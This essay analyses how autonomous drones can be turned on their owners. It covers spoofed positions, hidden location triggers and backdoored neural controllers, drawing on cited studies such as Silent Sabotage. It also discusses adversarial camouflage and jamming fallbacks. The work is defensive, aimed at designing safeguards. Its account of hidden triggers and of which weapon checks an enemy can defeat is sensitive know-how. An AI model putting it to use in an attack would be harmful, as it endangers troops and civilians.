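Nuclear locks would be hard to copy in full on a cheap drone, whose ordinary explosive remains dangerous even after its electronics are destroyed. The principle of keeping the authorising secret out of the weapon is much easier to copy, using a digital signature. Trajectory sensing would also have stopped the spoofed drone in the earlier example, which reported kilometre 11 while still on the runway, because its motion sensors would have detected no flight, but it would not have stopped a drone that had flown out and turned back.

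### Location triggers

A location trigger is a hidden condition that changes a weapon's behaviour when it reaches a certain place. An enemy who has added one to a weapon's software may not have to steer the weapon, because its owner will take it there. If that place is the owner's base, the weapon can behave correctly on every mission until it attacks the people who service it.

A hidden location trigger has the same result as spoofing, an attack on the base, but differs in almost every other way. Let *B* be the ground that the base occupies. A spoofed weapon over the base attacks because its reported position *r* is in the target area *A*. A weapon with a location trigger reports its true position *p*, so *r* = *p*, and it attacks because the enemy has added a second rule to attack if *r* is in *B*.

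| | Spoofed position | Location trigger |
|---|---|---|
| True position | At the base | At the base |
| Reported position | In the target area | At the base |
| Rule that permits the attack | The owner's area rule | A hidden rule from the enemy |
| Effect of better navigation | Prevents the attack | Makes the trigger more reliable |
| No-attack zone using the reported position | Fails | Works, if the hidden rule cannot override it |

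The last two rows show why a defence against one attack can be useless against the other. Detecting false signals does not stop a location trigger, because the signals are genuine. An offset would move a no-attack zone away from the base, whereas a location trigger leaves it in the right place. But if the altered software also enforces the zone, the enemy can make it ignore the zone. A separate component, preferably from a different supplier, therefore has to enforce the zone and be able to block firing by itself.

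### Why tests elsewhere miss a trigger

Suppose an army flies a new drone 1,000 times at a test range 800 kilometres from its bases, without a single wrong attack. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, the army can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000, but only for flights like the ones it tested. The drone's reported position was never inside *B*, so the hidden condition was never true. More flights like these would not have revealed it, and the failure rate at the base could still be 100 per cent.

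*Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Younesi, Lucia and Youssef, 2026) demonstrates this pattern in a simulated wheeled robot that monitors stock in a shop and returns to a charging station. A neural network, which is software that learns its behaviour from examples, controlled the wheels. The hidden behaviour stayed dormant until the robot entered a square 20 centimetres across near the station. One version was meant to stop the robot before it could recharge, and the other to make it speed up dangerously. The robot's normal driving did not get worse, and the researchers note that staff might mistake the fault for a freak accident.

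They also point out that an ordinary written rule could do the same thing but would be easier to find, because an auditor can read it. A neural network consists of learned numbers, so no line of code states the hidden condition.

Younesi and colleagues showed that such a trigger can work, but not that anyone could put one into a weapon. They assumed that the attacker already had access to the supply chain or the update system, and getting that access may be the hardest part. The trigger would also have been easy to find in one respect, because the robot visits the station regularly and one full working cycle in the actual shop should have set it off. They also mention triggers that combine a place with other conditions, such as the robot's direction or destination, which would be less likely to be set off by chance.

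The owner of a drone can run the same kind of test without flying, by giving the software the coordinates of each base in a simulator. If an army has 50 bases and tries each with every combination of ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the drone is armed, it has 50 × 1,024, or 51,200, cases to test, which a computer can easily run. Without a list of likely places, the army would have to test the whole country. A country 500 kilometres square contains 62,500 squares of two kilometres by two, which would bring the total to 64 million cases with the same conditions. The army therefore benefits from knowing which places an enemy would choose, although the test finds only triggers made from conditions that somebody thought to include.

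Other studies have used the robot's situation as a trigger instead of its location. *Silent Sabotage* (2026) describes robots run by language models whose hidden behaviour depends on the robot's own recent actions. It considers a customer who uses somebody else's model and cannot inspect its inner workings or full instructions. A military that buys a sealed product is in roughly the same position. *StepTrigger* (2026), a study of legged robots, notes that standard validation may not detect models with hidden triggers, because they behave normally when the trigger is absent. *SSD* (2025) ties interference with a drone's navigation to how the drone is moving and reports that this can greatly reduce the chance of detection. None of these studies involved a weapon, but together they suggest that a tester who checked only locations would miss many possible triggers.

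The closest case outside the laboratory involves trains. According to 404 Media's *Polish hackers repaired trains the manufacturer artificially bricked*, the manufacturer Newag programmed its Impuls trains to stop running once GPS showed they had spent a certain number of days at an independent repair company's workshop. Newag denies disabling the trains. Gizmodo's *How a group of train hackers exposed a right to repair* reports that the operator hired a group called Dragon Sector, which had a week to get the trains running and found the locks by comparing software from working and disabled trains.

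If Dragon Sector is right, trains in public service carried a location trigger, and their owner learned of it only when they stopped running. The group's method would not work directly on a fleet of drones that all received the same altered software, because every copy would match. The drones' owner would need a trusted version for comparison.

Inspecting a supplier's software can also lead to a lawsuit. Newag sued Dragon Sector and the repair firm SPS for defamation and copyright infringement, seeking €1.37 million for damage to its reputation, according to Krechetov and Savenkova's *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*. SPS was preparing a counterclaim, and Polish prosecutors and the antitrust authority took up the case. A military that wants to inspect its drones' software would be wise to secure that right in the contract.

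### UNIDIR's argument about long deployments

According to Vignard's paper, a software flaw shared by every weapon of a class may go unnoticed for longer if the weapons are autonomous, because the people responsible for them are further away and interact with them less. Long periods without contact also give an enemy more time to find and exploit the flaw. If the owner finds it first, it is still unclear whether anybody could repair the weapons remotely, recall them or at least shut them down.

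For comparison, the paper quotes 2016 figures on civilian software. The Heartbleed bug was in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years before anybody discovered it, and analysts estimated that similar flaws lasted ten months on average before they were found and fixed. Software tools have since made this faster, and in a contest that Vignard describes, machines were already competing in 2016 to find and fix flaws within seconds. This speed probably favours the attacker when a weapon is out of contact, because headquarters cannot send it the repair.

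An enemy could also leave a flaw dormant and trigger it without warning. Vignard imagines a weapon that attacks civilians, critical infrastructure or the forces that deployed it, and suggests that the owner might ground the whole class while investigators worked out whether the cause was a malfunction, human error or an attack. If so, turning one drone in a fleet of a hundred against a single base could take the other 99 out of service, at least for a while. The paper gives no example of this scenario happening.

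Using different software on different weapons would limit how far a flaw spreads. But the weapons then have to work together, and Vignard warns that systems from different suppliers may interact in unforeseen ways, perhaps even causing friendly fire. Testing all the combinations is difficult and expensive. Militaries therefore have to weigh the risk of a shared flaw against the risk of unforeseen interactions.

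Operators may also miss a warning sign because they have learned to expect surprises. A machine-learning system sometimes solves a problem in a way no person would have tried, which is partly why people want it. The more often it does this, the harder it is for a supervisor to judge from an odd manoeuvre whether somebody has tampered with it.

### Mass fratricide and the order to bomb your own base

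Scharre calls the worst outcome "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons turn on friendly forces. Scharre reaches it by imagining the Patriot of 2003 with nobody able to stop it. The Hornet shooting had such an unusual cause that it probably would not have recurred. But the wrong classification and failed IFF that together killed the Tornado's crew could have recurred whenever enough friendly aircraft flew past, and Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. In the war, operators could halt the system after each mistake, and the shootings, though tragic, did not change the war's course. An enemy who could make a whole fleet fail at once would have a strong reason to do so.

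Another advantage of people, in Scharre's view, is that they can refuse an order that makes no sense. Soldiers told by radio to attack their own side might well suspect a clumsy enemy trick. If they were given the coordinates of their own base as a target, they could dismiss them as an error.

The record only partly supports this. In the 2001 bombing near Kandahar, the B-52's crew received the coordinates of a friendly command post and bombed it. They were not on the ground there and had no particular reason to recognise the coordinates. The case shows that people can dismiss such an order only if they realise where the coordinates lead, not that they would knowingly bomb their own base.

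On 17 April 1999, during the Kosovo war, an American F-15E crew launched a guided weapon at coordinates where headquarters believed there was a mobile Serbian radar. The weapons officer steered it using the picture from its nose camera. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed a Serbian Orthodox church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar.

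The F-15E crew had evidence independent of headquarters, just as Stanislav Petrov had his own idea of how a nuclear war would start. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no such evidence. Scharre quotes an Army investigation that criticised Patriot crews for "trusting the system without question". A person who sees only the weapon's reported position on a map is therefore a weak safeguard, but one who also sees the camera image might recognise the runway.

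The cases probably make people look worse than they are, because sensibly cancelled strikes rarely lead to inquiries. They also raise doubt about Scharre's claim that thousands of people would hardly ever make the same mistake together. The military investigation of the Hornet shooting found that two Patriot batteries had misidentified the same aircraft. People who rely on the same false information can be wrong together, so a false map sent to a hundred crews could mislead most of them.

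Even then, the crews would not all attack at once, and the troops under the first bombs would call for them to stop. The mistake near Kandahar ended after one bomb. A hundred drones with the same location trigger and no radio link would keep attacking until they ran out of ammunition, because the troops on the base would have no way to call them off.

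## Whether simple fallback behaviour is more dangerous than complex behaviour

"Attack any person inside the box" is about as simple as a targeting rule can be. A drone that also looks for a particular model of tank, sends it a coded query and asks an operator for approval follows a much more complicated one. Engineers tend to trust the simpler of two machines because it has fewer parts that can fail. For a weapon that has lost some of its inputs, there is an argument for the opposite view:

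1. A simple lethal rule checks fewer things before the weapon attacks.
2. An enemy therefore has fewer things to falsify.
3. Jamming and spoofing take away the finer checks just when an enemy is present.
4. The checks that remain do not separate friend from foe.

If all of this is true, a weapon is most likely to attack the wrong people when it is in its simplest state. But each step of the argument holds only for some designs.

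### Fewer checks and fewer things to falsify

In the argument above, a simple rule is one with few conditions, even if the machine that carries it out is complex. The rule about people in a box has only two conditions, but recognising a person takes a neural network with a huge number of learned settings. A drone with a simple fallback also still carries all the software for its normal mode, plus more software that decides when to switch.

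Suppose an enemy is trying to make a drone attack the wrong people. The drone checks its position, and the enemy fools this check with probability 0.3. It also checks what its camera sees, and the enemy fools this recognition check with probability 0.2, as long as the check uses its own data. (The figures are invented.) If the drone attacks only when both checks pass, and the two are independent, the probability of a wrongful attack is

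0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

Now suppose the recognition software takes a shortcut. When a shape is unclear, the software looks up which vehicles ought to be at the drone's reported position and labels the shape accordingly. A false position then misleads this check as well, so the figure of 0.2 no longer applies. In general, the probability of a wrongful attack is

0.3 × *q*,

where *q* is the probability that the enemy fools the recognition check, given that the position check has already failed. If the checks are independent, *q* is 0.2. If they rely entirely on the same false data, *q* is 1 and the probability stays at 0.3, so the second check achieves nothing.

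A designer could also let the drone attack when either check passes. The probability of a wrongful attack is then

1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44,

which is worse than relying on either check alone.

The table below compares these designs and adds one with a third independent check, which the enemy also fools with probability 0.2. Each check is assumed to pass a real target with probability 0.9.

| When the drone attacks | Probability of a wrongful attack | Probability of attacking a real target |
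|---|---|---|
| Position check passes | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Recognition check passes | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Both pass, independent data | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| Both pass, same false data | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Either passes | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| Any two of three pass | 0.14 | 0.97 |

The drone with three checks is more than twice as likely to attack wrongly as the drone that must pass two. A single check that an enemy could fool only once in a hundred attempts would be safer than any design in the table. The danger therefore depends much less on the number of checks than on how the designer combines them, how strong each one is and whether they share data.

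A military might want the drone to attack when either check passes because, as the right-hand column shows, it would then hardly ever miss a real target. Few designers would write such a rule openly, but a pair of lethal fallbacks can have nearly the same effect. For example, a drone might normally need both checks to pass, but attack on recognition alone if it loses its satellite signal and on position alone if something blinds its camera. Each fallback looks reasonable by itself, but together they let an enemy choose which check to remove and which to fool. An enemy who can blind the camera need only fool the position check, which raises the probability of a wrongful attack from 0.06 to 0.3.

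It is hard to make protections independent of each other. A single event can defeat several that had seemed independent, which engineers call a common-mode failure. Scharre gives the example of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, which had backup generators in case it lost grid power and 30-foot walls in case of flooding. In 2011 an earthquake cut off the grid and raised waves of more than 40 feet, which came over the walls and disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators.

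An enemy can also be a common cause of failure, even when the checks share no data. Suppose that half of the enemy's units have skilled deception teams that fool the position check with probability 0.6 and the recognition check with probability 0.4, while the other half can fool neither. The average probabilities are still 0.3 and 0.2, but both checks now fail together with probability 0.12. A manufacturer that measured each check separately and multiplied the results, as if the checks were independent, would get 0.06, half the true probability.

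### What jamming takes away

Jamming tends to coincide with an enemy's presence, so a drone may rarely use its fallback until it reaches the front. The drone that normally requires both checks will attack on recognition alone if it loses its satellite signal. If testers play the enemy and the signal fails on one test flight in 100, the drone attacks wrongly on about 6 per cent of test flights. If jammers at the front remove the signal on half of its flights, the same drone attacks wrongly on 13 per cent of its flights there.

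It is a mistake to extend this argument to spoofing, because a spoofed drone stays in its normal mode. If the drone attacks a village because its normal rule was "any person in the box", the fault lies in the simplicity of that rule rather than in the fallback.

Jamming also does not always remove the most precise check. It can cut off the operator, the identification reply and the satellite signal, but it does not affect a camera, so a drone whose software can tell one model of tank from another can still do so without any radio signal. Losing the operator is serious, because no other check can detect that a target is surrendering or that the whole mission no longer makes sense. But a drone that switches to targeting "any person" after jamming does so because its designer chose that rule.

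Whether the remaining checks separate friend from foe also depends on where the weapon is. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) describes a weapon that may attack any unidentified moving vehicle in one area but not in another, for instance because an ambulance or a bus full of civilians is there. It raises the question of how designers could make sure that the weapon detects when it has moved into the second area. Machine learning researchers call this problem distributional shift, where software encounters conditions unlike those it learned from and may not detect the difference.

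Scharre thinks the risks of extremely simple autonomous weapons may be manageable if people use them only in limited, controlled contexts. Under the sea, for example, a weapon that attacks any military vessel is unlikely to meet civilian vessels that look like one. A crude rule does little harm there because people have already separated most military targets from civilians by choosing where to send the weapon. But an enemy can undo that choice by spoofing the weapon's position or capturing it, which is the best reason to worry about simple lethal rules.

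### The case against complexity

Scharre, however, worries mainly about complicated weapons. As a weapon gets more complicated, its operators find it harder to predict when it will fail, its testers cannot cover every situation, and its owner has more trouble finding flaws that an enemy might exploit.

Larger programs tend to contain more errors. Scharre cites figures putting the software industry's average at 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at the lower rates it would contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors, though most would probably be harmless. NASA reduced the errors in the space shuttle's software to zero, but that software had only about 500,000 lines and still required a great deal of work by teams of engineers.

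Complex systems also have too many possible states to test fully. A system with 40 yes-or-no conditions has about 1.1 trillion, and a computer that tried 1,000 a second would need 35 years to get through them. Scharre says complex systems may behave predictably and safely almost all the time, but nobody can confirm how they will behave in every situation, so operators don't know which situations to avoid.

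In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the best-known account of why such systems fail, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that the parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that a failure in one part immediately affects the next, with no slack in which to correct it. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, though they may still be rare.

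Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve in their pipes closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have revealed it. The reactor shut itself down, but its core was still hot and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let off steam and then stuck open, and its indicator light failed too. A third of the water in the core escaped. The automatic safeguards had all started within 13 seconds, but the operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that the relief valve was open.

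Each fault was minor, and the valve that drained the core was itself a safety device. UNIDIR generalises from cases like this, arguing that redundancy (adding backups in case a part fails) is a cause of accidents. Every backup is one more thing that can break or interact with the rest, and it makes the system harder to understand. Operators may also take more risks because they trust the backup. If this is right, adding a second check to a drone could make it more dangerous.

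Researchers have argued about the same question for guards at nuclear plants. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, experts urged Congress to add more guards. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan explained how this could reduce security. An extra guard might be working with the thieves, which Sagan counts as a common-mode error. Guards might leave the work to each other, and managers who felt well protected might take more risks. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error.

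In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn accepted much of this and suggested other ways extra guards could do harm, with some evidence that these had occurred at American plants. But he pointed out that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that adding guards would bring no substantial benefit.

Bunn's reply fits the drone well. Adding an independent recognition check to the position check cuts the probability of a wrongful attack from 0.3 to 0.06. Suppose the new check also creates an entirely new way for the drone to attack wrongly, with probability *x*. The total is then

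1 − 0.94 × (1 − *x*),

which stays below 0.3 as long as *x* is less than about 0.26. So the extra check would have to cause a wrongful attack about one time in four before the drone was better off without it. A badly designed check could do that, but it would be a very bad one.

High reliability theory, a more optimistic rival to Perrow's, holds that an organisation can run dangerous technology very safely if it trains constantly, makes safety its first priority and learns from near misses. Scharre's example is the US Navy's submarine force, which lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. The Navy then introduced a strict programme of checks on design, materials and construction. By 2003 it had lost only one more, which did not have the programme's certificate. Scharre doubts that armies in many countries could do the same for autonomous weapons. UNIDIR adds that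 a careful culture among operators may not help much if the weapon works out of their sight.

These are good reasons to distrust complicated weapons, but they do not establish that simple ones do less harm. Perrow's theory predicts that accidents will happen but not how often, and the choice between two fallbacks depends on that frequency. Experts who know a system well can disagree enormously about it. Before the *Challenger* disaster, people at NASA put the chance of losing a space shuttle at anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving higher estimates than managers.

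A weapon can be predictable and still do terrible harm, as a landmine does. Predictability also makes behavioural hacking easier, and UNIDIR notes that commanders would not want their weapons to act so predictably that an enemy could easily counter them. An enemy can learn a simple lethal fallback as easily as its owner can test it.

### Fooling image recognition

A complicated weapon's advantage depends largely on its recognition check, and researchers have repeatedly shown how to fool image recognition. In an experiment that Scharre describes, researchers showed neural networks pictures that looked to people like static or wavy lines. The networks identified them as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence, although they usually recognised ordinary pictures about as well as people. Requiring 99 per cent confidence before a weapon attacks would not have protected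 against pictures like these.

More recent work uses real objects. Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, designed clothing that looks like ordinary camouflage but hides its wearer from person detectors, programs that find people in images. They had the clothing made and tested it in real scenes from various distances and angles. Some of the researchers work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science. *PBCAT* (2025), which proposes a way to train detectors to resist such attacks, describes several earlier patterns and concludes that an outfit of this kind can hide a person from the best detectors.

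Clothing that hides a person from a drone does not make a friend look like an enemy. If the drone attacks only what it recognises, it will miss a person it cannot detect. But if it attacks everything in an area except what it recognises as protected, the same failure can kill someone it was supposed to spare. A recognition check is therefore much safer as a condition for attacking than as an exception to an order to attack. An enemy could not easily use the clothing in these studies to turn a drone on its owner's troops, because the enemy does not choose what those troops wear. Placing a decoy near the troops would be more practical.

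A second sensor may help less than it seems to. Many detectors combine an ordinary camera with an infrared one, which shows heat. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) presents an attack on detectors of this type and cites earlier work on a single physical patch meant to work against both kinds of image. If the software merges the two images before it identifies an object, the weapon has only one check, though a designer might count two.

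In the example, an enemy who learned to fool the recognition check nine times out of ten would raise the probability of a wrongful attack from 0.06 to 0.27. That is nearly as bad as having no recognition check, but not worse, because the enemy must still fool the position check. The results on image recognition are therefore a strong argument against letting a drone attack on recognition alone, but a much weaker argument for removing the recognition check from a drone that requires both checks.

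### A simple state that does no harm

The comparison so far covers only simple and complicated ways of continuing to attack. A weapon that stops attacking when it loses an input follows an even simpler rule, and its probability of a wrongful attack is then close to zero, compared with 0.06 for the drone that keeps both checks and 0.2 or 0.3 for a drone that keeps only one. Since the safest and the most dangerous fallbacks are both simple, the danger depends on whether the weapon can still attack and whom it can attack, not on how simple the fallback is.

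Scharre sorts the possible rules for a drone that loses contact into three:

- *Fail-safe*: the drone attacks only targets that people approved beforehand and does not use lethal force to defend itself.
- *Fail-dangerous*: the drone attacks only approved targets but may use limited lethal force in self-defence.
- *Fail-deadly*: the drone may also attack new targets that nobody has approved.

These rules are about equally easy to write, but they differ greatly in what they permit. Scharre's fail-safe rule is somewhat looser than a harmless fallback, because the drone still carries out attacks that a person has approved.

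Stock exchanges use a simple, harmless fallback for some of the most complicated automated systems. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes, and trading programs reacting to one another at least made the fall worse. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price drops too fast, whatever the cause. Circuit breakers can be wrong fairly often without doing much harm, and on one day in August 2015 more than 1,000 of them tripped. Scharre warns that a war has no regulator to call a halt, so each military would have to build circuit breakers into its own weapons.

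Stopping does not make every machine safe. The reactor at Three Mile Island shut down correctly and then overheated anyway. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, which handed control back to the pilots. The aircraft was flying normally, but the pilots misunderstood what it was doing and stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. An airliner has to keep flying and a reactor has to keep cooling, so their designers must find a safe way for them to do so after a failure. A weapon usually only has to hold its fire, so unless it is protecting somebody, its safe state is easier to reach than that of almost any other dangerous machine.

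UNIDIR nevertheless doubts that autonomous weapons can have reliable fail-safes, which it says may turn out to be a "pipe dream". Its doubts are most convincing about spoofing, which the software has to detect before any fallback can start. Suppose the software detects nine out of ten false positions and then holds fire. The probability of a wrongful attack falls from 0.3 to 0.03 for the drone that relies on position alone, and from 0.06 to 0.006 for the drone that also needs an independent recognition check. But when the software misses the deception, only the drone's normal rule protects the people below. A military that fitted a harmless fallback and kept "any person" as the normal rule would therefore solve the problem of jamming but leave much of the problem of spoofing.

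### The targeting tax

Makers may choose crude rules because they are cheaper. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argued in July that drones that attack indiscriminately are easier to build than drones that choose their targets well. On a battlefield, a drone has to avoid its own side's troops and equipment, see through camouflage and decoys, and find the weak points of armoured vehicles. Choussat thinks that so far only people can tell a camouflaged ally from an enemy. A drone meant to attack anybody only needs to recognise a human, which takes simpler sensors and less computing power.

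The article drew a long online discussion under the title *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*. One reply, which defends the article and is probably Choussat's own, predicts that drones will eventually be able to distinguish their targets, but that leaving this ability out will always be cheaper. It calls the difference in cost a "targeting tax" and warns of a race to the bottom if the tax is large. If the reply is Choussat's, Choussat seems to have coined the phrase there. The phrase resembles "alignment tax", an older term for the extra cost of making an AI system behave as people intend.

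The objection in the same discussion is that armies seldom want indiscriminate weapons. They already have cruder ways to kill everyone in an area, and they almost always want to kill only combatants, who are mixed in with people they want to protect. On this view, the difficulty of identifying targets will continue to limit the usefulness of drones. The reply is that this holds for most conventional fighting, but not for terrorism or for states that want to threaten civilians. Choussat's article had already acknowledged that discrimination is useful on the battlefield. An attacker who wants to kill civilians has no use for a targeting check, so an indiscriminate drone works as that attacker intends. The tax is relevant to failure by default only when an army wants its weapons to discriminate but economises on that ability.

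An army that counts only hits on enemy soldiers, and ignores everyone else it harms, may prefer drones that attack at random if discriminating drones cost enough more. How much more depends on who is in the area. Suppose each drone makes one attack. Where 40 per cent of the people are enemy soldiers, a drone that attacks at random hits a soldier 40 per cent of the time. If a discriminating drone does so 90 per cent of the time, it is the better buy unless it costs more than 2.25 times as much. Where 90 per cent of the people are enemy soldiers, a discriminating drone that hits a soldier 98 per cent of the time is worth only about 9 per cent more to this army than the random one.

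Even a callous army should therefore pay for discrimination in a town. It will be most tempted to skip it over a trench line that civilians have left, where an area rule also looks most defensible. If an offset then moves the attack to a village, the army will have saved its 9 per cent by leaving out the check that might have protected the villagers.

Evidence from Ukraine fits the objection better than it fits a race to the bottom. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes fully autonomous warfare as still an aspiration and human oversight as critical in decisions to attack. The unconfirmed test near Bakhmut is an exception. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that the drones attacked without human oversight once somebody switched them to "Terminator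 mode". If the report is right, a designer could make a similar setting the fallback when a drone loses its link.

Choussat also argues that a drone that makes all its decisions on board gives an enemy no human input to jam or spoof. One commenter replied that the GPS problem remains. Choussat's argument leaves this problem out, which is a serious omission for a drone with an area rule.

The targeting tax applies only to a weapon that goes on attacking. A drone needs no better camera or extra computing power to hold fire when it loses an input, so even a very cheap one can do it. The drawback for its owner is abandoned missions. If jammers cut the link on half of all flights, 100 drones that always hold fire after losing it do the work of 50. An army short of drones will notice that loss every day, but it may never see the wrongful attack that the fallback prevented.

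## Safeguards that end in a harmless state, and the rules that require them

A harmless fallback needs a trigger, such as a clock, a motion sensor or the absence of a valid order. Each trigger detects some failures and misses others, so an owner can still lose the base if a well-built safeguard relies on the wrong one.

### Limits on time and distance

The simplest trigger is a clock that disarms the weapon a set time after launch, whatever has happened to its link or position. Someone who captures the drone and recovers it the next day would find it disarmed. The time limit also caps any offset that an enemy builds up slowly. In the earlier example, an offset that grew by one metre per second took nearly three hours to endanger a base ten kilometres away. With a 15-minute limit, it could reach only 900 metres.

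A time limit does not prevent an attack caused by a sudden offset. The drone that turned round at kilometre 5 flew nine kilometres before it began to attack the base, which takes seven and a half minutes at 20 metres per second. The proper flight to the near edge of the box takes more than eight, so any time limit long enough for the mission also allows the attack on the base. The weapon also needs its own clock, because satellites supply time as well as position and an enemy may falsify both. An ordinary quartz clock is accurate enough for a limit measured in minutes.

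Keeping the drone disarmed until its motion sensors show that it is a minimum distance from its launch point, say five kilometres, does stop this attack. Unlike trajectory sensing, this can stop a drone that has flown out and turned back, but only if the designer measures the distance in a straight line and disarms the drone again when it comes back inside the limit. If the software only added up the distance flown, or left the drone armed once it had passed five kilometres, the drone would arrive at the base armed. The cheap inertial unit from the earlier example would be off by about 100 metres after seven and a half minutes of flight, when the attack would otherwise begin, and that hardly matters against five kilometres. After 53 minutes its error could reach five kilometres, so this safeguard also needs a time limit.

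This safeguard protects only the launch site. It does not protect a village at kilometre 7, a second base or a trench near the box. After capture it can even protect the enemy's crew, because a drone that the enemy relaunches measures the distance from the enemy's own position.

### Two positions inside the box

In the trench example, an alarm that compared the two position sources did not go off at the 500 metre offset, because its threshold had to allow for drift.

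A stricter rule needs no threshold. The weapon attacks only if its satellite position and its inertial position are both inside the box. If the satellite position is off by *d* and the inertial one by *e*, the ground open to attack is

(A − d) ∩ (A − e),

which is the overlap of two shifted boxes. However large the enemy makes *d*, this ground never extends beyond the box shifted by *e*, and *e* is only the error of the motion sensors.

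The trench was at 0 and the box ran from 300 to 1,300 metres. With a spoofed offset of +500 metres and an inertial error of +180 metres, the most the cheap unit drifts in ten minutes, the overlap runs from 120 to 800 metres. The trench is safe, but a patrol 150 metres in front of it could be attacked. Once the unit's drift reaches 300 metres, after about 13 minutes, the trench is exposed too.

The rule works only if the inertial unit takes no corrections from the satellites and starts from the correct position. If the drone copies its starting position from a spoofed receiver before take-off, both positions have the same error and the inertial one adds no protection. A crew can avoid this by entering the launch position from a surveyed map.

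This safeguard shrinks the area that the drone can attack. Even with perfect motion sensors, the 500 metre offset halves the depth of the box open to attack, and an offset of 11 kilometres leaves none of it. The enemy can no longer redirect the attack in this way, but can still prevent it.

### Self-destruction, seals, signatures and mixed fleets

Self-destruction and self-deactivation are meant to end the danger from a weapon that is lost or out of contact. A self-destruction mechanism blows the weapon up, which leaves a captor little to study but can hurt people nearby. Self-deactivation makes the weapon inoperable by using up a part it needs, typically a battery. This avoids an explosion but leaves the explosive intact, so a captor could reuse it or a child could find it.

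A designer also has to choose how soon either mechanism starts. If a drone destroyed itself whenever it lost its link, a short interruption would destroy it needlessly, and one jammer could destroy a whole fleet. A sensible design would have the drone hold fire at once, which the owner can reverse, and deactivate permanently when the time limit expires. Neither mechanism helps against spoofing that the software has not detected, because undetected spoofing does not trigger them.

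Tamper resistance protects against a captor who opens the weapon. A sensor in the casing can erase the keys and the targeting software when someone opens it, so a false alarm leaves the weapon in need of repair but kills no one. Tamper resistance doesn't stop false signals or commands sent over the link, because these don't require opening the casing. It also doesn't stop a location trigger installed at the factory, and it can make such a trigger harder to find by keeping the owner from inspecting the software.

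Requiring fresh human authorisation for each attack prevents a captor from reusing the weapon and prevents attacks based on outdated approvals, provided that the weapon never attacks without a reply. Each authorisation needs its own number as well as an expiry time, or an enemy could record a valid one and send it again. The operator should see the camera picture before authorising an attack. If each picture takes 30 seconds to check, one request from each of a hundred drones would take one operator 50 minutes.

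Running different software on different drones limits how many of them one flaw can affect. The fleet in the earlier example had a hundred drones with eight munitions each, and a 1 per cent chance on each mission that all of them would fail together. If the owner instead divides the fleet equally among four separately written programs, each with its own 1 per cent chance of failing, the average stays at eight wrong attacks per mission, but one flaw causes at most 200 instead of 800. The chance that at least one group fails on a given mission rises to about 3.9 per cent, which is partly an advantage because testers are more likely to see a failure.

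That calculation assumes that the four programs fail independently, but programmers tend to make the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. Over a million test cases, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Four good programs would also share any weakness from outside, such as a common satellite receiver or an order to attack any person in the box.

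### If jamming disarms a weapon, the enemy will jam

Most of these safeguards give the enemy an easy defence. If drones hold fire whenever they lose their link, the enemy only has to cut the link, and the drones will circle harmlessly until their batteries run out. An army that bought autonomous weapons because they work under jamming will not want such a safeguard.

Take a drone that has lost its link and whose position may be false. If it holds fire, its owner gains 0. If it attacks, the owner gains *V* when the position is true and loses *L* when an enemy has spoofed it, which happens with probability *s*. Attacking pays on average if

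(1 − s)·V − s·L > 0,

which is the same as

s < V / (V + L).

If the loss from a strike on the owner's own troops is twenty times the gain from a good strike (*V* = 1, *L* = 20), the limit is 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent.

The relevant *s* is the spoofing rate among jammed drones, which may be far higher than the rate across all flights. Suppose an enemy jams 20 per cent of flights and spoofs 2 per cent, all of which are also jammed. Then 10 per cent of jammed drones have a false position. An owner who used the overall rate of 2 per cent would choose to attack and would lose an average of 1.1 per jammed flight.

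The enemy can also change *s*. Suppose that spoofing a jammed drone costs the enemy *c*, that the enemy gains whatever the owner loses, and that drones attack on a fraction *a* of the flights on which they are jammed. Spoofing then improves the enemy's average result by a·(V + L), so it pays whenever

a > c / (V + L).

With *c* = 2.1, the enemy gains from spoofing when drones attack on more than 10 per cent of jammed flights. If they attack less often, the enemy stops spoofing and the owner is tempted to attack more. In equilibrium, drones attack on 10 per cent of jammed flights and the enemy spoofs 4.8 per cent of jammed flights. The owner's average gain from attacking is then 0, the same as from holding fire. A lethal fallback therefore recovers none of the value lost to jamming if the enemy can spoof easily and learns quickly.

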